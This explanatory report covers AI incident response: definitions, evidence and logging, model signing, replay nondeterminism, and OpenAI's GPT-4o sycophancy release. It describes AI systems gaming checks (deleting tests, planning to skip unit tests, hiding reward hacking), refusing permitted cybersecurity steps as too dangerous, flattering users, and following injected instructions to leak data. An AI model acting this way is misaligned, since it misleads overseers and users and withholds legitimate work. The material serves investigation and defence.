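# Failure modes of AI systems in incident response: misspecification, drift, hallucination, bias and reward hacking

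## What counts as an AI incident and how one is investigated

AI incident response means noticing that an AI system has caused harm, limiting the damage, finding out why it happened and preventing a repeat. Most of its procedure comes from computer security. The hardest part is usually root-cause analysis, the structured search for the conditions that produced an incident rather than its symptoms. Five failure modes recur in AI systems. They are misspecification (the goal was wrong), drift (something changed over time), hallucination (the output had no support), bias (errors affected some groups of people more than others) and reward hacking (the system optimized its score instead of doing the task).

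Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, now uses. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury to people or damage to their health
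- disruption of critical infrastructure or its management
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", so a near miss is a hazard. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Use includes misuse, intentional or not. Harm can also occur before release, for instance when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary text.

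Organizations define AI incidents differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), written for the American investment firm In-Q-Tel, includes potential harm in its definition, so a delivery robot that stops just short of a child is an incident under that definition but a hazard under the OECD's.

The OECD definition also does not specify a cause, and public records seldom identify one. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD finds its cases in news reports, which language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) objects that voluntary and press-based collections lack the sensitive material, such as a model's written reasoning, that could explain a failure. Finding the cause therefore requires an investigation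 by someone with access to the system.

### The stages of a response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the response to a security incident into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) keeps these phases for AI. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which focuses on findings that can survive a challenge in court, adds an explicit step for preserving evidence. Combining security incident response with forensics gives six steps after preparation: detect, contain, preserve, diagnose, repair and report.

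A failure is treated as an incident only if someone detects it. A crashed server is easy to spot, but a chatbot that gives fluent wrong answers can appear to its operators to be working normally. *AI incident response plans*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, recommends setting a baseline of normal performance for comparison and giving customers and business partners a way to raise complaints. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) notes that many cases first come in as ordinary security alerts and are linked to the AI only after later analysis.

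During containment, operators decide what to keep running before anyone knows the cause of the incident. The cause can stay unknown for weeks, and Brennen wants every organisation to write a short-term containment plan before it deploys a system. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends isolating the smallest possible unit, for example by switching to another model or cutting off one external service, and leaving the rest alone. This only works if operators can see which unit is malfunctioning; otherwise they tend to shut down everything.

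A team has to preserve evidence while it contains the incident, because restarting a service can wipe its memory and a hasty correction can overwrite the document that misled the model. Some of the best evidence is also the shortest-lived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that operators rarely store the full text that was in a model's context when it responded. Investigators need different records to answer different questions, so saving only the harmful output limits what they can find out.

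In diagnosis, investigators determine which condition, or combination of conditions, produced the harm. They list the possible causes and test them against the records, often by replay, which means running a recorded input again, unchanged or with one element altered. They may not find a single cause. Microsoft warns that bad behaviour can emerge from training data, later fine-tuning, the user's situation and retrieved documents acting together, and that a response process must be able to continue without certainty.

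During repair, responders decide what to change and whether the change worked. IAPP advises them to run documented tests for the known harm and check whatever feeds into the system or depends on it before returning the system to service.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserves the term "incident reporting" for formal notification to a designated authority, which the law requires in some cases. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 items for a report, seven of them mandatory. The framework is for policymakers who want to see patterns across many cases. One mandatory item is the AI system's part in the event, with options that include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. Because the system's name and version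 and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional, a report can meet the framework's requirements without giving an outside investigator a way to repeat the failure.

### Where a fault can lie

A deployed AI system has many parts, which often belong to different organisations. The provider supplies the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. The easiest way to see the parts is to follow one request through an online shop's assistant.

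When a customer types a question, the scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the model, puts the system prompt in front of it. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before every conversation. The scaffold may also search a retrieval store, a collection of documents such as price lists and returns policies, and add the passages it finds. Together, this text is the assembled context. The model uses its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, to predict what text should come next, and the sampling settings govern how the software chooses from the prediction. If the resulting text requests a tool, such as a look-up in the order database, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. A person then reads the answer and acts on it.

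Harm can start at any of these points, and Ezell and colleagues collect several cases. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, released in April 2025, flattered users excessively because of a fault in its weights. OpenAI said the cause may have been a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok raised alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in the system prompt. The scaffold is at fault when a programming agent fails to fix a bug because the code around it passes on only some of the error messages. Tools can cause harm when an agent has more access than its task needs. They can also be unavailable. For example, a support agent that hits a usage limit on the order database may give generic advice instead of its usual specific advice.

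The retrieval store can hold a document that is false, out of date or confidential. Users also contribute to incidents when they trust an answer they should have checked or make an ambiguous request, such as asking for "a concise summary" instead of "a three-sentence summary".

Sampling makes AI faults harder to reproduce than most software faults. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process for the next token. One different draw early in an answer changes the context for everything after it, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

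A replay that doesn't reproduce the fault therefore proves little by itself. If a fault appears in one run out of twenty, ten independent replays will all look normal about 60 per cent of the time. Sampling is also not the only source of variation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add changes to the contents of retrieval stores, unannounced model updates by providers, and hidden routing, in which a provider sends requests to different models without telling the deployer.

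In Ezell and colleagues' framework, cognitive errors are flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They are the causes closest to the harm, but they arise from how developers built the system and the circumstances in which it ran. An investigator who finds that the model made a mistake, such as misreading a request, therefore still has to explain why.

### The five failure modes

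Misspecification is a difference between what somebody wanted and the goal, instruction or training objective they stated. For example, a grocer tells its ordering assistant to choose the cheapest delivery but forgets to mention that fresh fish must arrive the next day, so the assistant follows the instruction and sends the fish by slow post.

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the deployed system itself. IAPP gives the example of a model whose training data predates the COVID-19 pandemic. If such a model had forecast office lunch sales for 2020, it would have been badly wrong even if its software had not changed.

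A hallucination is output that a system presents as fact but that neither the supplied material nor the world supports. For example, a travel assistant might give opening hours for a museum that does not exist. Bias is a systematic difference in errors or outcomes between groups of people that the task cannot justify. A telephone booking system that mishears callers with one regional accent far more often than other callers is biased, even if its average accuracy is high.

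Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. For example, a coding assistant asked to make failing tests pass might delete them. Ezell and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning during an evaluation contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code.

One incident can easily involve several of these failure modes, because the terms describe different aspects of a failure. Misspecification concerns the goal, drift concerns change over time, and reward hacking concerns the system's strategy. Hallucination describes a single output, while bias describes many outputs in aggregate and is generally invisible in any one of them.

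Suppose an airline trains its assistant to earn high ratings from customers. Ratings are a proxy, a measurable substitute for the good service the airline wants. Customers rate pleasant falsehoods as highly as good advice, so the objective is misspecified. The assistant learns to promise refunds because promises raise its ratings, which is reward hacking. One promise cites a refund rule that never existed, which is a hallucination. Another cites a rule that the airline abolished in spring but left in the retrieval store, so drift is also involved. If an audit then finds false promises twice as often in Spanish conversations as in English ones, and nothing in the task justifies the gap, the assistant is also biased.

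The label matters because each cause needs a different repair. The airline has to change the training objective if the assistant pursues ratings, and update its documents if the assistant cites abolished rules. If the assistant invents rules, the airline has to check answers against the real ones. To close the gap between languages, it has to measure each language separately and probably needs better Spanish data. If the airline blames "hallucination" when the cause is an outdated page, and buys a newer model, that model will read the same page and make the same promise.

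The cause of an AI incident is easy to misdiagnose. The Japan AI Safety Institute observes that operators who monitor only inputs and outputs struggle to distinguish between contaminated retrieval data, a faulty external service and a hallucination. Fixing the wrong cause can also make the next investigation harder. In research that Ezell and colleagues cite, penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking could lead them to hide the undesirable behaviour rather than stop it, leaving developers without a warning sign.

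### Faults and attacks

All five failure modes can occur without an adversary, but an investigator must also consider whether someone caused the harm on purpose. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Attackers can tamper with a retrieval store in much the same way.

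Raunak and Cihon (2026), in the NIST presentation *AI Incident Management*, propose dividing AI incidents into attacks that compromise the security of an AI system and harm from misuse or malfunction. Their examples of malfunction include hallucination and reward hacking. The division matters in practice because NIST's established incident-response guidance addresses cybersecurity incidents (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*), while in May 2026 NIST was still planning its recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

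In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021, cited by Brennen, found no attacker in 95 per cent of them. That supports looking hard for ordinary faults, but the figure is a poor guide to current systems. It predates the spread of agents that read email and web pages and then act on what they find, and a sample of public reports will miss attacks that nobody recognised. By 2025 security researchers had shown that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's sensitive data, as Ezell and colleagues describe.

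Attacks and faults can look identical from the outside. The Japan AI Safety Institute imagines a factory whose planning agent reads an external report containing hidden instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night. The developer insists that the model is normal, the provider reports an unexpected command, and the factory never learns the cause because it has no records of its own. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a financial assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be a poisoned training set, a corrupted retrieval entry, a prompt injection, a model update or weak controls on the payment tool.

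Misuse blurs the boundary further. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains the AI Incident Database, separates accidents, security incidents and misuse. However, he counts misuse as a security incident if the provider had meant the model to refuse the request, so the same harmful answer can fall into either class depending on the provider's intent.

An incident can have other causes even when investigators find an attacker. When a malicious web page hijacks an agent, the page is one cause, and Ezell and colleagues would count inadequate filtering of the agent's inputs as another. Blocking the page stops that attack, but other attacks can still get through the inadequate filtering.

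## The records an investigation needs

An investigator can test a suspected cause only if someone kept the records needed to test it. Ezell and colleagues sort the useful records into activity logs, system documentation, and information about the system's tools, and match each item to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and retrieved text help find faults in the task or environment. Scaffold logs and change logs help find faults in how developers built the system. Reasoning traces, model responses and timestamps are relevant to every kind of cause, including errors in how the model handled its input. Random seeds and similar settings mainly help reconstruct the incident.

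### What each record can prove

The assembled context shows whether a false statement came from outside the model. Suppose an online shop's assistant promises a refund under an abolished rule. If the old rule is in the context, the model probably repeated it. If the rule is absent, the model made the claim without support from the context. A model may ignore a document it received, so the context cannot show which passages affected the answer. To find out, an investigator replays the request without the suspect passage.

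Operators should save the final text sent to the model as well as the conversation and documents it came from. A scaffold may shorten a long conversation or leave out a document that does not fit, and investigators can reproduce those steps later only if they have the same scaffold version and the same documents. A deployer's copy of the text can still be incomplete, because it omits any instructions that the provider adds on its own servers.

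Tool traces list each call with its arguments, result and time. Investigators can use them to tell whether an agent chose the wrong file to delete or received the wrong file name from a search tool. Operators should keep results in full, including error messages. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) cites a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents comply with harmful requests. Some of its error messages contained a folder path with the word "benchmark", which signalled to the model that it was in a test, and researchers only discovered this later.

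A tool trace does not prove what happened outside the scaffold. For example, a payment service may accept a request and then fail to make the payment. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the tool's state before, during and after the interaction, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent should also be unable to edit its own trace, since a system that games its score could falsify the trace too.

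Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while working towards an answer. They can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan, which gives investigators a specific hypothesis to test. But Ezell and colleagues, citing 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues, caution that this text does not always match the reasoning behind the final output. A trace may omit some of the influences on the answer. For example, a loan assistant could write only about income when the applicant's postcode changed the decision.

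A plan to cheat written in a reasoning trace is stronger evidence of cheating than the absence of such a plan is of honest behavior. Investigators can check a trace by replaying the task. They change a factor that the trace mentions and see whether the answer changes, then do the same with a factor that it omits. Dubois and colleagues point out that some models and setups give no access to reasoning traces.

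Scaffold logs record the inputs and outputs of each piece of code around the model, such as input filters and the parser that turns the model's text into tool calls. An investigator can use them to check whether a wrong order number came from the model or from the parser dropping a digit. If the system contains several models, such as one that writes answers and one that checks them, each needs its own log. Investigators can use scaffold logs to rule out faults in the surrounding code, but not to determine why a model wrote what it did.

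Investigators can use logs to tell whether an agent scored poorly because a program was missing or because it refused to act. Dubois and colleagues ran agents on 40 cybersecurity puzzles, ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. A missing program would have left errors such as "command not found" in the tool results. When the researchers read low-scoring transcripts, they found that agents had declined to take key steps, often calling them too dangerous. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of these refusals, because the models phrased them in many ways. A keyword search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour did not occur.

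A snapshot of the retrieval store preserves its documents as they were at a known time. It can prove that an outdated price list was available on the day of the incident, but not that the search returned the list or that the model relied on it, so investigators also need the assembled context. The snapshot should include the search index, because re-indexing can change which passages the scaffold retrieves even when the documents stay the same. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical fraud case, the firm finds that a suspicious entry in the store does not reproduce the harmful advice by itself. The provider then traces the advice to poisoned training examples.

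Sampling settings include the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks the next token, and the seed, a number that starts the random generator. A fair replay requires these settings, but they do not identify a cause. Using the same seed does not guarantee an identical answer. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to AI models, describes repeated requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

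Change logs list changes to the model, system prompt, scaffold, tools or documents, with their dates. They can identify a change as a possible cause by showing that it came before the harm, but they cannot show that it caused the harm, particularly if several changes went live together. They also omit any update that the provider did not announce. Ezell and colleagues want the log to cover the training data, human feedback and learning methods behind every new model version.

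Training data and its history help explain where a learned behaviour came from. The AI Incident Database attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias", a label that Ezell and colleagues consider imprecise. If investigators had the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers in training, they could check whether the raters had introduced the bias. Statistical methods can also estimate which training examples contributed most to an output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat these estimates as indicators rather than proof, because in large models they are often approximate, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce.

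### Model hashes and version strings

Before investigators test a model, they need to know that it is the one involved in the incident. If they have the model's files, they can check this with a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash.

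A model usually consists of several files, so one hash is seldom enough. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a signed list that covers the whole collection. The process has five steps:

1. A program computes a hash for each file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. For extremely large files it can hash portions separately.
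2. The program writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest. It can also compute one hash for the whole manifest, which then serves as a short identifier for the model.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key that nobody else should have.
4. Before using the model, the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that it belongs to the expected developer.
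5. The recipient computes the hashes again from its own copy of the files and compares each one with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has built a working tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature each time someone uses it. Signing early matters because an insider could alter the files between the end of training and publication. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature format, which works with any type of model file. The signature stays separate from the model, so developers do not have to repackage anything. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

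A stolen private key would let an attacker sign a malicious model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a developer can reduce that risk by obtaining a certificate that names the person or training job responsible and is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the certificate and signature in a transparency log, where the company can spot a model that an insider has signed in its name without permission.

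A matching hash proves that the files in hand are identical to the files the developer signed. It leaves at least four parts of the running system unproved:

- The system prompt is separate from the weights, so an operator can rewrite it without affecting the hash.
- Routing may send a request to a different model while the signed files sit unused on another server.
- Numerical precision can change after loading. Serving software may convert 16-bit weights to 8-bit numbers in memory to save space, and the files on disk stay the same.
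- The serving code can contain errors that degrade the output of unchanged weights.

A signature also doesn't show that a model is accurate or fair, as the Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges. A hash mismatch doesn't show how much a model's behaviour has changed. Saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash but may not change the behaviour, while altering a few weights could change the behaviour a great deal. Fine-tuning a model or saving it at lower precision creates new files, which need their own signature.

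Most deployers don't have the model's weights. They call the model over the internet and receive a version string, the provider's name for the model that responded. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested model and the responding model. If a deployer requests "the latest version", the responding model's name can show the day the provider switched to a different model. But the provider chooses that name, and the deployer cannot verify it. Some services also pass requests on to other companies' models, and OpenTelemetry warns that a log may name the wrong provider.

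Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore ask for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines an attestation as an authenticated statement about a piece of software, such as a developer's signed claim about how it built a model. Existing attestations of this kind describe the files, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun want evidence about the particular response that caused harm.

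A provider could come close by signing a short statement for every response, with the manifest's hash, the configuration and the time. The deployer would still have to trust the provider to fill in the statement honestly, unless independent hardware measured what was running. Without any attestation, an outside investigator can test the current model but cannot prove that it is the one that failed. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, the regulator preserves the transcripts and version strings, then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

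### Which evidence disappears first

Digital investigators traditionally collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with a computer's memory and ending with archived files. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this order of volatility to AI systems, ranking evidence in nine levels.

| Level | Evidence | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, including intermediate calculations | Instruments installed before the incident; recovery is rarely possible with current tools |
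| 2 | Assembled context | Logging or interception while the system handles the request |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Network capture that is already running |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer and running state of the scaffold | A memory copy and software that can interpret it, which is still immature |
| 5 | Logs of requests, responses and routing | Whether the operator enabled logging |
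| 6 | Retrieval store | A copy made before the documents or index change |
| 7 | Saved tool traces and agent memory | A scaffold that records them |
| 8 | Weights and saved training checkpoints | Cooperation from whoever holds the model |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Cooperation from the original developer |

The order is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested the investigation procedure on a large set of real cases. Evidence in the first three levels exists after an incident only if somebody was recording beforehand. A deployer that did not keep logs may therefore have nothing of its own to examine. It must then ask the provider, which usually holds the evidence in the last two levels, where records last much longer.

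Responders can do the most damage at the middle levels. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, is often the quickest way to stop harm, but it also replaces the configuration that was running when the harm occurred.

Suppose the shop's staff discover that the assistant is promising refunds under the abolished rule. An engineer restores yesterday's system prompt, yesterday's documents and the previous scaffold, then restarts the service, and the false promises stop. Since three things changed at once, the engineer does not know which caused the problem, and no copy of the faulty state remains to test. The team may reinstall the same faulty component with its next update.

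If the engineer had copied the prompt, documents, scaffold and logs first, the team could run the customer's question against the faulty state and restore one component at a time. To avoid prolonging the harm while it makes the copies, the shop can first disconnect the refund tool or send customers to human staff, then roll back once the copies are made. If the team hashes the files as it copies them, it can show later that nobody altered the evidence.

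### Why a replay can fail at temperature zero

The same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights. They generated 1,000 tokens each time at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

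All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but the answers diverged from that point.

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1.

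Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one AI chip, and every result was identical down to the last bit. The lab showed that the main cause of differences between repeated runs was not the unpredictable order in which the chip's thousands of small processors can finish their work, which many engineers had blamed.

The main cause was other people's requests, which the server processes together in a batch. The batch size varies with traffic, and the kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, split long sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The effect is usually too small to matter, but it can reverse the ranking of two candidate tokens that are almost equally probable.

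The researchers then rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The deterministic version was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, or 42 after some improvement, compared with 26 seconds for standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the method.

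The experiment used one prompt and one model, so its figures don't show how often other systems will diverge. It does prove that a correct log and a temperature of zero don't guarantee a matching replay. For an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call, after which the two runs may have little in common.

Deterministic software makes replays consistent with each other, which helps an investigator change one element and attribute any difference to it. It may not recreate the original answer, because the incident happened under ordinary kernels and a batch size that nobody recorded. Results can also vary between chip models and software versions, so the log should include both. Deployers that use a provider's model over the internet generally can't control the chips, software or batch size.

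### A log record for one agent step

The table below shows a sample record, with invented values, of one step by the shop's assistant. A customer has asked for a refund, and the model outputs a request for a look-up in the order database.

| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end time | 5 October 2026, 14:03:22.418 to 14:03:24.007 UTC | To compare the step with the change log and the database's own log |
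| Conversation and step number | conv-7184, step 3 | To put the steps in order and notice a missing one |
| Agent version | 2.4.1 | To find the exact scaffold code and system prompt |
| Requested and responding model | shop-model-latest; shop-model-2026-09-12 | To detect a change of version or route |
| Model hash | Not available from provider | To prove which files were loaded, if the deployer runs the model itself |
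| Serving software, chip and precision | Not available from provider | To reproduce the arithmetic as closely as possible |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, top-p 1, seed 100 | To replay the step under the same settings |
| Assembled context | Full text in encrypted storage, with its hash | To test whether the input supports the output |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, version 7; store snapshot 1192 | To find outdated or altered sources |
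| Reasoning trace | Not supplied | To suggest causes, and to show that the trace was unavailable rather than lost |
| Model output | Full text of the look-up request | To separate the model's request from what the scaffold did with it |
| Tool call | Order look-up, version 3.2, order 5521 | To confirm which action the scaffold carried out |
| Tool result | Delivered 2 September; no error | To see what the model learned from the tool |
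| Scaffold events | Input filter passed; no text removed; no retries | To expose faults in the surrounding code |
| Hash of the previous record | 64-character value | To reveal later deletion or editing |

OpenTelemetry's draft conventions cover many of these fields. They require the type of operation and the provider's name, recommend recording the temperature and the model that responded, and specify recording the seed if the request includes one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's version and an identifier for the data source. The conventions for a model call have no field for a model hash or numerical precision.

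The larger gap is that the fields for the system prompt, the messages to the model and the model's answers are all "opt-in", so logging software can follow the conventions without saving any of the text. An operator that accepts these defaults will have a record of when the model answered and how many tokens it used, but not of the customer's question or the text of the answer.

### Privacy and retention

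Leaving text out protects privacy. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and an earlier version of its specification, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required logging software to let operators turn off the capture of prompts and answers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a complete log of an office agent may contain other people's emails. Storing these records longer gives thieves and curious employees more time to reach them.

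Short retention periods can destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters. Ezell and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day limit, the record of a false promise would be gone if a customer noticed the problem after six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements under which they stored no data unless the law required it. Without that data, a full investigation may be impossible, although strict rules on who qualifies for these agreements could reduce some incidents, such as misuse.

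Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a limited period and extend that period when an investigation begins. They would also allow longer storage from the start where harm is more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. An incident report could contain a redacted copy, with the complete version available to investigators on request. To preserve the logs, staff must be able to suspend automatic deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

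Operators can also keep different parts of a record for different periods. They might delete conversations after a month but keep the times, versions, settings and hashes for a year. If a customer later produces a copy of a conversation, the operator can compute its hash and check it against the log. The hash cannot restore a lost conversation, though, and someone could identify a short message by hashing likely guesses. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this guessing by anyone without the key.

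Redacting names, locations and languages protects users but makes bias harder to investigate, because those details may be the only way to find out whether a system fails one group more often than another. An operator that needs to check for bias has to keep some of this information, preferably apart from the conversations and with tighter limits on who can read it.

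## Misspecification: the goal or instruction was wrong

An AI system with a misspecified goal can cause harm even when every part works as designed. The logs may contain no errors, so an investigator who works from a checklist of attacks and malfunctions can miss the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list data poisoning, prompt injection, drift and several other root causes, but not a wrong goal. Their closest entry is "benign but harmful behavior", in which a correctly functioning model produces a harmful output without an attack. An investigator who chooses that entry still has to find out what goal the model was following.

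Developers state goals in three places:

- The training objective is the score that training pushes a model to raise. It shapes the weights, so its effects can appear in any conversation.
- The written instructions include the system prompt, policies and the description of a particular task. The model receives them with each request, and its weights stay the same.
- The acceptance metric is the set of test results that a developer relies on to approve a release. It determines which candidate model or prompt reaches users.

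A failure can sometimes be described as a problem with either the system or the task. Ezell and colleagues observe that a reward function is part of the system but also encodes a goal that comes from the task, and they advise analysts to choose whichever description leads to a useful repair. A developer might redesign the reward or communicate the goal better.

### How a proxy selects the wrong answer

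Let R(y) be the value of an answer y as the developer intends it, and R′(y) the score the developer can compute. Since nobody can measure R directly at scale, training favours answers with a high R′. If y* is the answer with the highest R′, the loss from using R′ instead of R is the highest available R minus R(y*).

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to put their savings into a café whose rent would exceed its likely takings. The training score R′ combines an expert's grade, which equals R in this example, with a score T from users' ratings. If users' ratings have weight w, then R′ = (1 − w)R + wT.

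| Answer | R | T | R′ at w = 0.2 | R′ at w = 0.5 | R′ at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the café would lose money | 8 | 5 | **7.4** | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Praises the idea, then mentions the rent | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| Calls the idea brilliant | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | **8.0** |

The candid answer scores highest while w is below one third. Between one third and 0.6, the softened answer scores highest, though its R is one point lower. Above 0.6, flattery scores highest, and the user gets an answer worth 4 when one worth 8 was available. Nobody asked for flattery, and only w changed, not the two signals. An investigator therefore needs the weights as well as a list of the signals.

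R′ can agree with R on most answers and still fail this way, because training favors answers with the highest R′, so it tends to find ones that R′ scores too highly. The same applies when y is a candidate model and R′ is the metric used to accept it. Using cost as a proxy for health need also creates a gap between R′ and R, as does a faulty score that a system learns to exploit.

### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

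An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two post-mortems, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

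In the later stages of training, OpenAI gives a model prompts, rates its responses with several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This corresponds to raising w in the café example.

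The release tests gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results, users seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports from interviews with employees that the winning candidate, known internally as HH, also made users more likely to return each day. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The acceptance metric therefore relied on user approval, as the new reward signal did, and could miss the same problems.

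Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal test record. An investigator would need to read the channel and the approval documents to check this.

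OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers. It released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

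The version OpenAI restored was also a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included that version. If OpenAI had gone back further, it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The journalists also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was in general use for only a few days, so that total is weak evidence of how much harm HH caused.

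There is good evidence that the April update made sycophancy worse. The evidence that the thumbs signal in particular was responsible is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and neither post-mortem describes retraining the model without that signal. OpenAI's written instructions were correct. Ten weeks before the incident, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced the Model Spec as a definition of how the company wants its models to behave. Its rules, which the blogger thezvi listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included "Don't be sycophantic".

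### The Grok incident of July 2025

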